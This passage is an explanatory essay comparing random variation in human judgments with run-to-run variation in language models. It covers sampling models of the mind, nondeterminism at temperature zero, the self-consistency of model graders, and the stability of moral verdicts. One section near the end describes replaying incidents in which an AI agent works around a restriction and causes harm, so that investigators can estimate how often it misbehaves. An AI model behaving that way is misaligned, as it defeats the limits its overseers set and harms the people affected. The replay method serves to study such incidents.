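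However, dominance only helps people choose if they notice it. In *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) offered people a choice between two gambles. The first had a 5% chance of $6, a 3% chance of $91 and a 92% chance of $99. The second had a 2% chance of $6, a 3% chance of $8 and a 95% chance of $99. The second is better, but most people chose the first. People may therefore do well on simple pairs because they can see which gamble is better without weighing the two. That would also explain the low error rates, so the results with dominated gambles are stronger evidence against simple slips than for varying preferences.

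### Answering by drawing a few samples

Sanborn and colleagues propose a more general explanation. Working out the probability of every possibility would take far too much computation, so the mind considers a few possibilities at a time, choosing likely ones more often. When someone is asked the same question again, they consider different possibilities and may reach a different answer.

In one model, a person estimating the chance of rain on a random day in England calls to mind a few days, counts the rainy ones, and adds one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day to avoid extreme answers. If two of five days were rainy, she answers (2 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 43%. If she recalls three rainy days out of five next time, she answers 57%. Such answers vary most for events with a probability near one half. With five days, the standard deviation is about 16 percentage points if half of all days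 are rainy and about 10 if one in ten is. Experiments have found this pattern in people's repeated estimates, and adding a bell-shaped error of constant size to each answer does not reproduce it.

The model also needs a way for possibilities to come to mind. Sanborn and colleagues suggest a local search, based on a family of algorithms that statisticians call Markov chain Monte Carlo. Suppose someone glances at a photograph of a crowd, and her beliefs about its size follow a bell curve centred on 50 people with a standard deviation of 10. The number she currently has in mind is 56. One step of the search goes like this:

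1. She considers a nearby number chosen at random, say 60.
2. She compares how plausible the two numbers are. On her curve, 60 is 73% as likely as 56.
3. She moves to 60 with a probability of 73%, and otherwise stays at 56. If the new number had been more likely than 56, she would always have moved.
4. Wherever she ends up is her next sample, and the next step starts from there.

In symbols, where *p* is the height of her curve:

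probability of moving = min(1, *p*(new) / *p*(current))

None of this has to be conscious. Over many steps, the search visits each number in proportion to its probability, although it compares only two numbers at a time. One step changes the number by only a few people, whereas two independent draws from her curve would differ by 11 on average. If a researcher asks again shortly afterwards, the search resumes near where it stopped, so the second answer tends to resemble the first, a pattern called autocorrelation.

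This simple search does not naturally produce large jumps, and it can get stuck in one cluster of plausible answers when there are several separate ones. A more elaborate version runs several searches at once. One follows the person's actual beliefs, while the others follow a flattened version of them, in which unlikely numbers are easier to reach. The flattening works like raising a language model's temperature. Occasionally the main search swaps places with one of the others, and the number in mind may jump from 56 to 35. Most changes are then small, but very large ones occur more often than they would under a bell curve, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed.

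In *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise*, Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2022) looked for autocorrelation and heavy tails in people's responses. Thirty participants pressed a key each time they thought a set interval had passed, typically about a thousand times. Ten others typed the names of animals as they came to mind. The researchers measured autocorrelation by comparing the strength of slow and fast fluctuations in each series. As *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains, independent draws give a slope of 0 on this measure, a random walk gives −2, and human answers usually fall in between. People's answers therefore depend on many earlier answers, not just the last one. Of the 30 people who judged time, 17 showed both this kind of autocorrelation and heavy tails, as did 9 of the 10 who named animals.

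The search with several parallel chains was the best fit for 28 of the 30 people in the timing task, but the simple search was the best fit for 7 of the 10 people in the animal task, so no single algorithm fitted everyone best. Other theories can also explain the slow fluctuations. *Critical dynamics of endogenous fluctuations predict cognitive flexibility in the Go/NoGo task* contrasts two of them, a brain operating at the boundary between different states of activity and a slowly fading memory of past trials. *Does sample rate introduce an artifact in spectral analysis of continuous processes?* describes the origin of the fluctuations as still under debate.

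Another prediction is that answers vary less when people can draw more samples. Li and Powell (2025), in *Mental Sampling in Social Judgment*, asked people how likely they and others were to do everyday things. As predicted, people were more consistent about themselves than about an acquaintance. But their consistency about someone was only weakly related to how much time they had spent with that person, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the samples are simply memories.

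Applying the theory to moral judgments is still an extrapolation, because its best evidence comes from estimates of time, number and probability. Sanborn and colleagues say they have not yet extended their full model to preferences.

### Or a cause that nobody measured?

A person could also follow fixed rules and still look random. If a magistrate's leniency depended entirely on how well she slept, her decisions would be predictable to a researcher who recorded her sleep and look random to anyone else. Mood, fatigue, the previous case and a remark at breakfast might all affect decisions in the same way. Some such causes are real, since one asylum decision influences the next.

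Spicer and colleagues tested whether people reverse their choices because of the questions that came before. Many experiments shuffle the questions between repetitions, so a gamble may follow an attractive one the first time and an unattractive one the second. The researchers instead gave each person two fixed orders in alternation, so that the first block of questions matched the third and the second matched the fourth. If preceding questions caused the reversals, choices should have been more consistent between matching blocks than between the others. They were not, either in this experiment or in a second one. One weakness of the first experiment is that matching blocks were always two apart, while the others were one or three apart, so the comparison assumes that consistency falls steadily with distance.

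Agreement between a person's repeated answers fell by roughly three percentage points for each block separating them. This could mean that some slowly changing state affects choices, that a local search resumes near its last position, or that people remember their recent answers.

Mood and fatigue usually change over hours or days, so they can hardly explain why 19% of gamble choices disagreed within a single session, or why 23% of people in Jenke and King's surveys changed their answer within minutes. But if people answer by a local search that takes many steps a minute, the starting point should stop affecting their answers well within a week. The errors that casino visitors shared between guesses took about eight days to halve, which seems too slow for such a search. Lasting moods, remembered answers or a favourite method of estimating are more likely causes. Sampling and unmeasured causes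 probably each explain part of the variation, with sampling more important within a sitting and unmeasured causes more important between days.

Researchers could further separate the effects of mood from independent noise, for example by asking the same person about many different cases each day and checking whether the answers shift together. Independent noise would mostly cancel out in each day's average, but a harsh mood would shift it.

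Researchers could also hold the suspected causes constant by testing people at the same hour, after the same amount of sleep and with the same preceding cases. The more these causes matter, the further the reversal rate should fall. Another option is to change one cause on purpose, for example by keeping people awake. If everyone becomes harsher, lack of sleep has a predictable effect. If people's answers spread out in both directions, tiredness is making their thinking noisier.

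A third approach is to vary what happens between two repetitions. Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy*, had 56 people estimate the number of objects on a screen. Averaging a person's two estimates improved accuracy only if other trials came between them. This fits a local search that needs time to move away from the first estimate, although people may also have remembered and repeated their previous number. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by separately testing whether participants remember their first answer.

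No experiment can prove that the remaining variation has no cause. Every choice that looks random may depend on the exact state of millions of neurons. But if nobody can measure that cause, the variation is effectively random to anyone trying to predict a person's answers.

### How far the likeness to a language model goes

If the sampling theory is right, people and language models both draw their answers from a distribution instead of always giving the most likely one. Both will therefore answer consistently when a case is clear but vary when it is close. Sanborn and colleagues also note this parallel, saying that advanced AI systems tend to sample because this makes their output more realistic.

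In the theory, a mind samples because it cannot work out the whole distribution. But a language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so it can draw one without a local search.

When a language model answers with a single letter, the scores it assigns to the options are essentially the same in every run, and randomness enters afterwards, when the letter is sampled. This resembles response noise in humans. When the model reasons in writing first, a word sampled early can change the rest of the argument, which is closer to computational noise.

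A language model's randomness comes from an explicit random number, which an engineer can replay or bypass, but nobody has found an equivalent in people. Mental strain makes people's choices less predictable, but it may also change what they pay attention to, so it is a poor substitute for raising a model's temperature.

Separate runs of a language model are also independent, unlike a person's repeated answers, where the first can influence the second. The closest parallel to human autocorrelation occurs within a single run, as when a model writes five estimates in one reply.

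An engineer with access to a model's scores can read off the exact probability of a one-letter answer, but we can only estimate a person's probability by asking her the same question repeatedly. If she picks patient A with a probability of 86%, ten answers will give an estimate with a standard error of 11 percentage points, even if she forgets each answer before giving the next. When a model reasons in writing before answering, we also need repeated runs to estimate the probability, because there are too many possible lines of reasoning to add up. However, a thousand independent runs reduce the standard error to about one point.

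## How much do language models vary when the same question is asked again?

Recent language models repeat their answer to the exact same moral question roughly 86 to 99% of the time. Some vary much more when they grade other texts. Rewording a moral question usually changes more answers than repeating it, so a model can be very consistent on one prompt and still give the opposite answer to a slightly different one.

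### Why answers differ even at temperature zero

The same prompt can produce different text when sent twice, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, traces these differences to rounding.

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. A language model's scores come from very long sums, so they depend slightly on the order of the additions.

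That order changes because companies process many users' requests together in batches. The software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches, and batch size depends on how busy the service is. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating the same calculation on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, which counts against the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

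The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. This change increased the time for one job from 26 seconds to 42. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), another team later reduced the slowdown from about 62% to about 34%.

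Rounding can change the chosen token only when the top two scores are almost equal. A model with an 86% chance of answering A to the kidney question would therefore pick A every time at a temperature of zero. Long answers contain more near-ties, and one changed word can change everything after it. This may be why models that write out long reasoning varied more than others in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9%. When the software stored numbers with more digits, the variation almost disappeared.

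A fixed seed does not solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the random draws but not the effects of batching, so Cohere's promise of identical text for identical seeds also depends on how a company runs its servers.

A temperature of zero can also hide how a model's probability is spread across answers. A model that gives A a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will both answer A every time. Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this apparent precision hides variation that sampling would show.

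### Grading the same text three times

Researchers often use language models to grade the output of other models. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models grade the same material in three separate runs. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

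| Judge | Is this summary accurate? | Which chatbot did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Because chance disagreement on a yes-or-no answer cannot exceed 50%, these figures imply that two runs of Llama disagreed on at most about 34% of the summaries, and two runs of Qwen on at most about 11%. On the chatbot comparisons, where the judge could also declare a tie, Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. In each of the other cases, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so two runs of Qwen disagreed, on average, at least about 26% of the time.

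Consistency also varied with the quality being graded. When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were consistent with themselves on coherence and factual consistency, but all three models had low self-agreement on fluency. Part of the reason may be that most machine-written summaries are fluent. If nearly every summary gets the same score, the disagreement expected by chance is small, so a few changed scores lower alpha a lot.

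Turning off sampling did not make the judges more accurate. On the yes-or-no task, accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average single run with sampling, which is within the normal variation between runs.

### Newer judges and consistent mistakes

Some newer language models used as judges are much more consistent from run to run. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-4-31b graded 10,486 messages from online discussions about public policy, also in three runs. For 98.9% of messages, it gave the same verdict on relevance all three times.

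The model also scored the relevant messages on seven aspects, such as how well the writer justified a position and how respectfully they treated opposing arguments. Its scores matched between runs 85 to 96% of the time, depending on the aspect, but the total of the seven scores matched only 55.8% of the time. A change in any one aspect usually changes the total, and multiplying the seven rates together gives 53%, close to the observed figure. The same runs can therefore look highly consistent or much less so, depending on whether a researcher reports agreement on each aspect or on the total.

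Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, tested two recent Claude models as judges of fiction by having each grade the same 89 passages five times. On a scale of 0 to 10, Opus 5's scores for a passage typically had a spread of 0.71, compared with 0.27 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet's scores varied less because it gave almost every passage a zero on one quality, which made those scores consistent but of little help in telling passages apart on that quality.

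Ono Filho also got a retest by accident, because two experimental conditions produced exactly the same text and Opus graded each set independently. The median of five grades was the same in both sets for 91% of passages on surprise but only 71% on coherence. Single grades would have matched less often than these medians.

A language model can give consistent scores that are still inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older models graded 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and the other for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly (0.28 and 0.34) with the average grade from nine people. The more consistent model was also the less accurate, and graded the answers 23 points too high on average. The nine people agreed closely with one another, so noise in their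 grades cannot explain the mismatch.

In the terms used for human judges, these models had almost no occasion noise but a great deal of lasting error, which running them again would not have revealed. The study is small, and the models graded the often poor output of a very weak chatbot, so the exact correlations may not carry over to other material.

### Reruns compared with other sources of variation

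A model's score on a test depends partly on luck in its answers and partly on which questions the test happens to include. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the same arithmetic that separated occasion noise from disagreement between experts. If the model has a probability *pᵢ* of answering question *i* correctly:

total variance = variance of *pᵢ* across questions + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

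The first term, which Wang calls data noise, comes from differences in difficulty between questions. The second is sampling noise, which Wang calls prediction noise.

Sampling noise can matter less than the choice of questions when a researcher studies one model, but more when the researcher compares two. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each question in the easy half of a test and a 10% chance in the hard half. The variance between questions is 0.16 and the sampling variance is 0.09, so the choice of questions matters more. If a second model has the same chances on the same questions, difficulty cancels out when we subtract one model's result from the other's on each question. Only sampling noise remains, and its variance is 0.18 because the two models' random draws are independent and their variances add up.

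Different models tend to do poorly on the same questions. Wang compared many pairs of models question by question and found that sampling was usually the larger source of noise. On 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from sampling was typically at least twice the standard error from the choice of questions. On a set of programming tasks, it was about six times as large for two versions of a model that had started from the same checkpoint. Wang calculates that on a programming test with 164 questions, a researcher who runs each model once and doesn't pair the results by question needs a difference of about 12 percentage points to tell two models apart. Pairing the results and averaging repeated answers can reduce that to between 2 and 4 points.

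Messing found nearly the opposite when models judged whether chatbot replies were safe. Three judges graded 141 replies using five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. Disagreement between judges about which replies were unsafe was the largest source of variance, at 43.9%. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

The figure for temperature shows how much the average verdict depends on the temperature setting, not how much verdicts vary at one setting, so it doesn't measure sampling noise. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings with a single run each would reduce the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording. Extra reruns would add very little, since using all five wordings and eight runs would reduce the standard error by only another 3%, at about 13 times the cost.

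The two results are compatible. Wang's models often had to write long solutions, each involving hundreds of random draws, while Messing's judges only had to choose a label, and 94% of the labels were "safe". Messing also varied the judges and the wording. Wang's main comparison did not, so it could not rank those sources of variation against sampling noise.

The variance that a study leaves unexplained can include more than sampling noise. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. A separate program scored each answer as positive, neutral or negative. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in those scores and the brand for 1.5%, while 69% was unexplained.

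The 69% includes more than random variation between runs. Most questions appeared only once for each combination of brand, language and service, so the figure also includes effects of particular combinations, such as a brand that does badly in only one language. In a corrected version of the study, Żatuchin warns against treating the whole figure as random variation and withdraws earlier estimates of how many repeats researchers need.

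Even the share for language depended heavily on the English answers, falling to 5.1% without them. English answers received 591 of the 668 negative scores, and English was the only one of the eight languages in which the scoring program had documented training for this task. The difference between English and the other languages may therefore come from the scoring program rather than from what the models wrote.

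### Moral questions, rerun and reworded

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) comes closest to the human studies that repeat a moral question after a delay. In that study, models received exactly the same prompts again days or weeks later. Claude Haiku gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Luna did so 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days.

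These rates may include more than sampling noise, because a company can change a model or the software around it between two dates. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, a 2026 replication study, found that GPT-4o's refusal rate on an identical trolley-problem prompt shifted markedly between collection dates, and attributed the shift to changes in how the company was running the model. Researchers can check for such changes by comparing pairs of runs from the same day with pairs from different days. If sampling is the only cause of disagreement, both kinds of pairs should disagree equally often.

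Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) compared reruns with rewording on a much larger scale in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and asked four models, all from 2024 or early 2025, who was at fault. Depending on the model, the verdict changed across three runs of the same story for 4 to 13% of stories.

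The researchers then edited the stories without changing the moral conflict. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view, or in the first person but without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3%. The models' verdicts were more likely to change on stories where reruns had already given different verdicts, just as people are least consistent on close cases.

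Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of trivial edits is largely within the noise of rerunning. That probably understates the effect, because the two figures count different things. The 4 to 13% is how often three runs are not unanimous, while the 7.5% is how often one run on an edited story departs from the majority of three runs on the original. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and the model picks one of them with probability *p*. Writing *v* for *p*(1 − *p*):

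probability that three runs are not unanimous = 3*v*

probability that a fourth run departs from the majority = *v*(1 + 4*v*)

Since *v* is at most ¼, the second probability is between one-third and two-thirds of the first. Sampling noise alone should therefore have changed between 2% and 7% of verdicts on average across the four models. Trivial edits seem to have had a small effect of their own, though this calculation is approximate because the real task had five possible verdicts.

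The temperature also matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a temperature of 0.4, and the models gave their verdict before explaining it. At 0.4, a model that would answer A 86% of the time at a temperature of 1 answers A about 99% of the time, and two runs disagree 2% of the time instead of 24%. The comparison with rewording would probably be less one-sided at a temperature of 1.

Changing the task instructions had an even larger effect. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, or received the instructions in a different place, their verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. But this sample was balanced to include equal numbers of stories for each type of verdict, so it probably contains more contested cases than the full set.

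*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) separates prompt sensitivity from sampling noise more directly. Four small open models endorsed a proposed action 24% of the time when the question was phrased positively and 77% of the time when it contained a simple negation. The scoring method counted too many answers as endorsements, so the true gap may be smaller. But the models were no less sensitive to negation when they always chose the top-scoring token, so random sampling cannot be the cause.

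Another approach is to run each wording many times and compare the most common answers, which are much less noisy than single ones. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), the most common rating was the same across three wordings in 50 to 75% of moral dilemmas, depending on the model. Where it differed, it may have moved by only one step, so a difference does not imply that the model reversed its view. The models' rankings of the dilemmas hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.87 between wordings.

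Models' answers to values questionnaires seem more sensitive to wording than their decisions in described situations. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five rewordings each of a standard 40-item values questionnaire and a set of everyday decisions. The results varied by 9.3% of their average for the questionnaire and by 2.5% for the decisions. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to how often the models chose each value, but these totals over thousands of decisions can stay the same even if many individual choices change in both directions.

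### Are tuned models steadier than people?

Companies train most of these models further, or tune them, to behave as assistants, and their answers often vary very little between runs. The two Claude models changed 1 to 3% of their answers to moral questions, while people reversed 14% of their judgments of sacrificial dilemmas after a week. Luna changed its answers about as often as people did. These comparisons are rough because the questions were different.

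Models can be extremely consistent when choosing whether to gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, a made-up currency, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times at a temperature of 1 and estimated the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble.

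| Model | Standard deviation across reruns, in tokens | Largest shift when all choices appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 1.459 |

Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models, although the paper's text calls it the most stable. It had the highest figure, and higher figures mean more variation. Presenting all eleven choices together instead of separately shifted its estimate by almost one and a half tokens, far more than the typical variation between reruns.

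Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more consistent because they are more likely to calculate the gamble's average payoff, compare it with the sure amount, and choose the larger. The average payoff is 10 tokens, so the decision is easy for a model that follows this rule unless the sure amount is also 10. Older OpenAI models were more cautious and less consistent.

If this explanation is right, the models give consistent answers because they treat the question as arithmetic. People who did the same would also rarely change their answers, but participants in the experiments on repeated gambles usually reversed between 10 and 25% of their choices. There is no agreed formula for weighing a kidney patient's waiting time against her dependents, so a model that always makes the same choice between gambles may still vary in its answers about kidney patients.

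It is also unclear how much of the consistency comes from tuning, because none of these studies compares the same model before and after tuning. The version of Llama 3.1 that graded so inconsistently in *Rating Roulette* was also tuned, so tuning alone is not enough to make a model consistent.

### Do models have dispositions of their own?

Low variation between runs doesn't show that a model has a character. All models might give much the same answers, or one might simply score everything higher than the others. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tried to separate these possibilities by having ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale. They then split every rating into parts:

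rating = overall average + word + model + model's own view of the word + remainder

Some models give higher ratings in general, which corresponds to level noise in human judges. Models also differ in how they rate particular words, which corresponds to stable pattern noise. The remaining variation is between the five runs.

On average, differences between words that were consistent across models explained 32.1% of the variance in ratings. Differences in how individual models rated particular words, beyond their general tendency to rate high or low, explained 16.9%, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. The remaining half or so came from that general tendency and from variation between runs. On the morality scale, the models' average ratings differed substantially.

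A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own unusual ratings on the other scales as from those of other models. So the models seem to have stable dispositions, at least when they rate single words.

However, Kriegmair and Wulff repeated each question with the same prompt, so part of the 16.9% could be a model's lasting reaction to that wording. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), researchers reversed the order of the answer options on tests of sexism, racism and morality. One small model then gave a consistent answer only 19% of the time on the sexism test. Such a model may respond more to an option's position than to its meaning, and it could do so very consistently from run to run. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences survive in richer contexts or predict how models behave.

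### Turning one incident into a rate

When an AI agent misbehaves once, we learn that it can happen but very little about how often. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of a thousand, a laboratory that runs it a thousand times has a 63% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Another agent might do the same thing in nine runs out of ten, and a single incident from each wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

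Investigators can replay an incident of model misconduct to estimate how likely the model was to misbehave. They restore the instructions, files and earlier messages that the model had at a chosen moment, let it continue many times, and count the runs in which it misbehaves again. The UK AI Security Institute used this method in October 2026 to study one such incident.

If a fraction *p* of *n* independent replays end in misconduct, the standard error of the estimated rate is:

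√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 30 of 100 replays end in misconduct, the estimated rate is 30% with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 21% and 39%. If none of the 100 replays ends in misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no cases in 100 replays about one time in twenty.

The answer depends on where the replays begin. If an agent has a 5% chance of deciding early on to work around a restriction, and then an 80% chance of causing harm, replays from the beginning would give a rate of 4%, while replays from just after the decision would give 80%. A company that wants to know how often ordinary use will end badly needs the 4% rate, while the 80% rate is useful for judging whether the agent would turn back after a bad start.

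Investigators can also change one detail, such as a sentence in the instructions, and compare the rates. This takes more runs than estimating a single rate. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, 100 replays of each version give a difference with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is too large for the result to be convincing. With 400 replays of each, the standard error is about 3 points.

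Restoring the model is usually easier than restoring its environment. If the original agent used live websites or wrote to real people, the investigators have to build a substitute, and the model may behave differently because of a detail they got wrong. The estimated rate then reflects prompt sensitivity as well as sampling noise, and more replays in the same substitute will not remove that error.

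## Do people or language models vary more on the same task?

Language models have given more uniform answers than people in nearly every study so far that compares the two directly. But most of these studies compare repeated runs of a model with the spread between different people, which includes lasting disagreements as well as occasion noise. In the study that comes closest to comparing like with like, people changed their answers over two weeks four to five times as often as a model did between two runs. Part of that gap arises because a person's state can change in two weeks, while a rerun uses exactly the same prompt.

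### What a fair comparison needs

A judge's answer depends partly on the state the judge is in. For a person, the state *S* includes mood, tiredness, recent memories and surroundings. For a model, it consists of the full text of the prompt, the settings and the version of the model. If *Y* is the answer to one case, its variance splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

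In words, the total variance is the average variance within a state plus the variance of the averages between states. Rerunning a fixed prompt holds *S* constant, so it measures only the variance within a state. A person who answers again a week later is in a new state, so both kinds of variance can make her answers differ. They differ less if she remembers her first answer and repeats it.

| What differs between two answers | Person | Language model |
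|---|---|---|
| Only chance | Momentary noise in an unchanged state | Repeated run of the same prompt |
| The state | Change of day or mood | Reworded or reordered prompt |
| The judge | Different people | Different models |

Nobody can observe a person's momentary noise directly, because hearing a question changes the person's state. The closest anyone can get is to ask the same question again within a few minutes, as Jenke and King did.

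Rewording a model's prompt is only loosely comparable to putting a person in a bad mood, because rewording alters the question itself and the experimenter decides how much to alter it. In the study of Reddit conflicts, retelling a story from another point of view changed about three times as many verdicts as trivial edits did. For both models and people, the variance between states, such as prompt wordings or moods, therefore depends on which states a researcher includes.

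Whether people or language models vary more can depend on which sources of variation are counted. Suppose a judge and a model each sentence the same imaginary burglar many times, and the judge never remembers her earlier sentences. If her state stayed the same, her sentences would have a standard deviation of 3 months. Her average also shifts from day to day, with a standard deviation of 4 months, so the standard deviation across days is √(3² + 4²) = 5 months. The model's sentences have a standard deviation of 4 months on a fixed prompt, and its average shifts between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 months, for a total of √(4² + 5²) = 6.4 months. The model therefore varies more than the judge. But if lasting differences have a standard deviation of 12 months between judges and only 2 months between models, including them raises the totals to 13 months for judges and 6.7 months for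 models.

| Comparison | Person (months) | Model (months) | Varies less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in an unchanged state | 3 | 4 | Person |
| Different days, different wordings | 5 | 6.4 | Person |
| Different people, different models | 13 | 6.7 | Models |
| One person on different days, one model on one prompt | 5 | 4 | Model |
| Different people, one model on one prompt | 13 | 4 | Model |

This judge varies less than the model when both stay in one state or both move between states. She appears to vary more when she answers on different days while the model's prompt stays the same, or when a researcher measures variation across a group of her colleagues instead.

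The answer also depends on which figures from earlier studies are compared. People's 14% reversal rate on moral dilemmas is higher than the 1 to 3% of answers that two Claude models changed on a repeated prompt, but lower than the 24.3% of verdicts that changed when researchers retold the Reddit stories.

### One model's runs against many people

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences differed from one another significantly less than the judges' did. But the judges' variation is between people, so, as with the Polish exam results, lasting disagreement can't be separated from occasion noise.

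The Haifa researchers also argue that the models were more accurate than the judges, because the models deviated less from the judges' average sentence. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, they treat that average as a conservative benchmark, and reason that a model closer to it than the judges are is also closer to any plausible truth. This doesn't follow, because a judge's distance from the average of all judges measures noise, not bias. Suppose the judges average 8 years with a standard deviation of 2, a model always gives 6.5, and the right sentence is 12. The model is closer to the judges' average than a typical judge is, but its squared error is 5.5², or about 30, while the judges' mean squared error is 4² + 2² = 20.

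Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, gave three models from 2024 a transcript of a mock trial for sexual assault in 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race and job, the number of accusers and the delay before the report. Each model rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100, 32 times for each version. The standard deviation of the ratings was 2.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1. In the original experiment with human participants, the standard deviation ranged from 22 to 32 points across versions.

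The human figures compare different people reading the same version, and the models' figures pool all 24 versions, so neither measures how much one person or model would vary when judging the same version again. The number of accusers alone explained 35% of the variance in the models' ratings, so the models must have varied less on any single version than across all 24.

Sun and colleagues think the models may be more consistent because they don't get tired or emotional. That could be part of the reason, but fatigue makes one person's judgments vary from one occasion to the next, and the study's human data show only how people differ from one another.

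For the software consultants, occasion noise made up about 40% of the noise variance. If the same held for mock jurors, one juror's ratings on different days would have a standard deviation of 14 to 20 points, still above all three models. If an immediate retest reveals only about 40% of the occasion-noise variance, as the casino guesses suggest, the standard deviation for a juror in an unchanged state would be 9 to 13 points, about the same as for GPT-4o and o1. These shares come from very different tasks, so this rough adjustment shows only that the choice of comparison could remove most of the gap between jurors and models.

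The gap is also smaller for verdicts than for ratings. The models voted guilty 21% of the time and people 49%. Two model verdicts picked at random from the whole experiment would therefore differ 33% of the time, compared with 50% for two human verdicts.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports that three models varied far less than laypeople and legal professionals across six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Here too, the human variability presumably includes lasting differences of opinion. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored whether the outcome was just, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. People weighed both. Weighing two considerations produces more close calls than attending to only one, and answers vary more in close calls. The models may therefore have been more consistent partly because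 they mostly considered only one of the two.

### When no person faces the same case twice

A second Haifa study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), uses real criminal cases. The models' sentences were consistent across repeated runs and between models, and they correlated strongly with the courts' actual sentences. But a court sentences an offender only once, so the study can't compare the models' variation across runs with a judge's variation on the same case.

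*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) comes closer to measuring variation within a person. It uses data from an experiment in which people acted as sellers in 60 rounds of an auction. In each round, the seller set a reserve price (the lowest price at which the item would sell) between 0 and 100. GPT-4o and two Claude models then played the same game, with 40 simulated sellers per model.

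The standard deviation of reserve prices was 23.3 for people and 7.6 to 11.7 for the models. Each figure pools 2,400 prices from 40 sellers over 60 rounds, so it combines differences between sellers with changes from round to round. Some of those changes were systematic. The number of bidders varied between 1 and 10, and people kept raising their prices as it grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26. Raising the price with the number of bidders departs from the best strategy and increases the standard deviation, but it isn't noise if a seller does it consistently.

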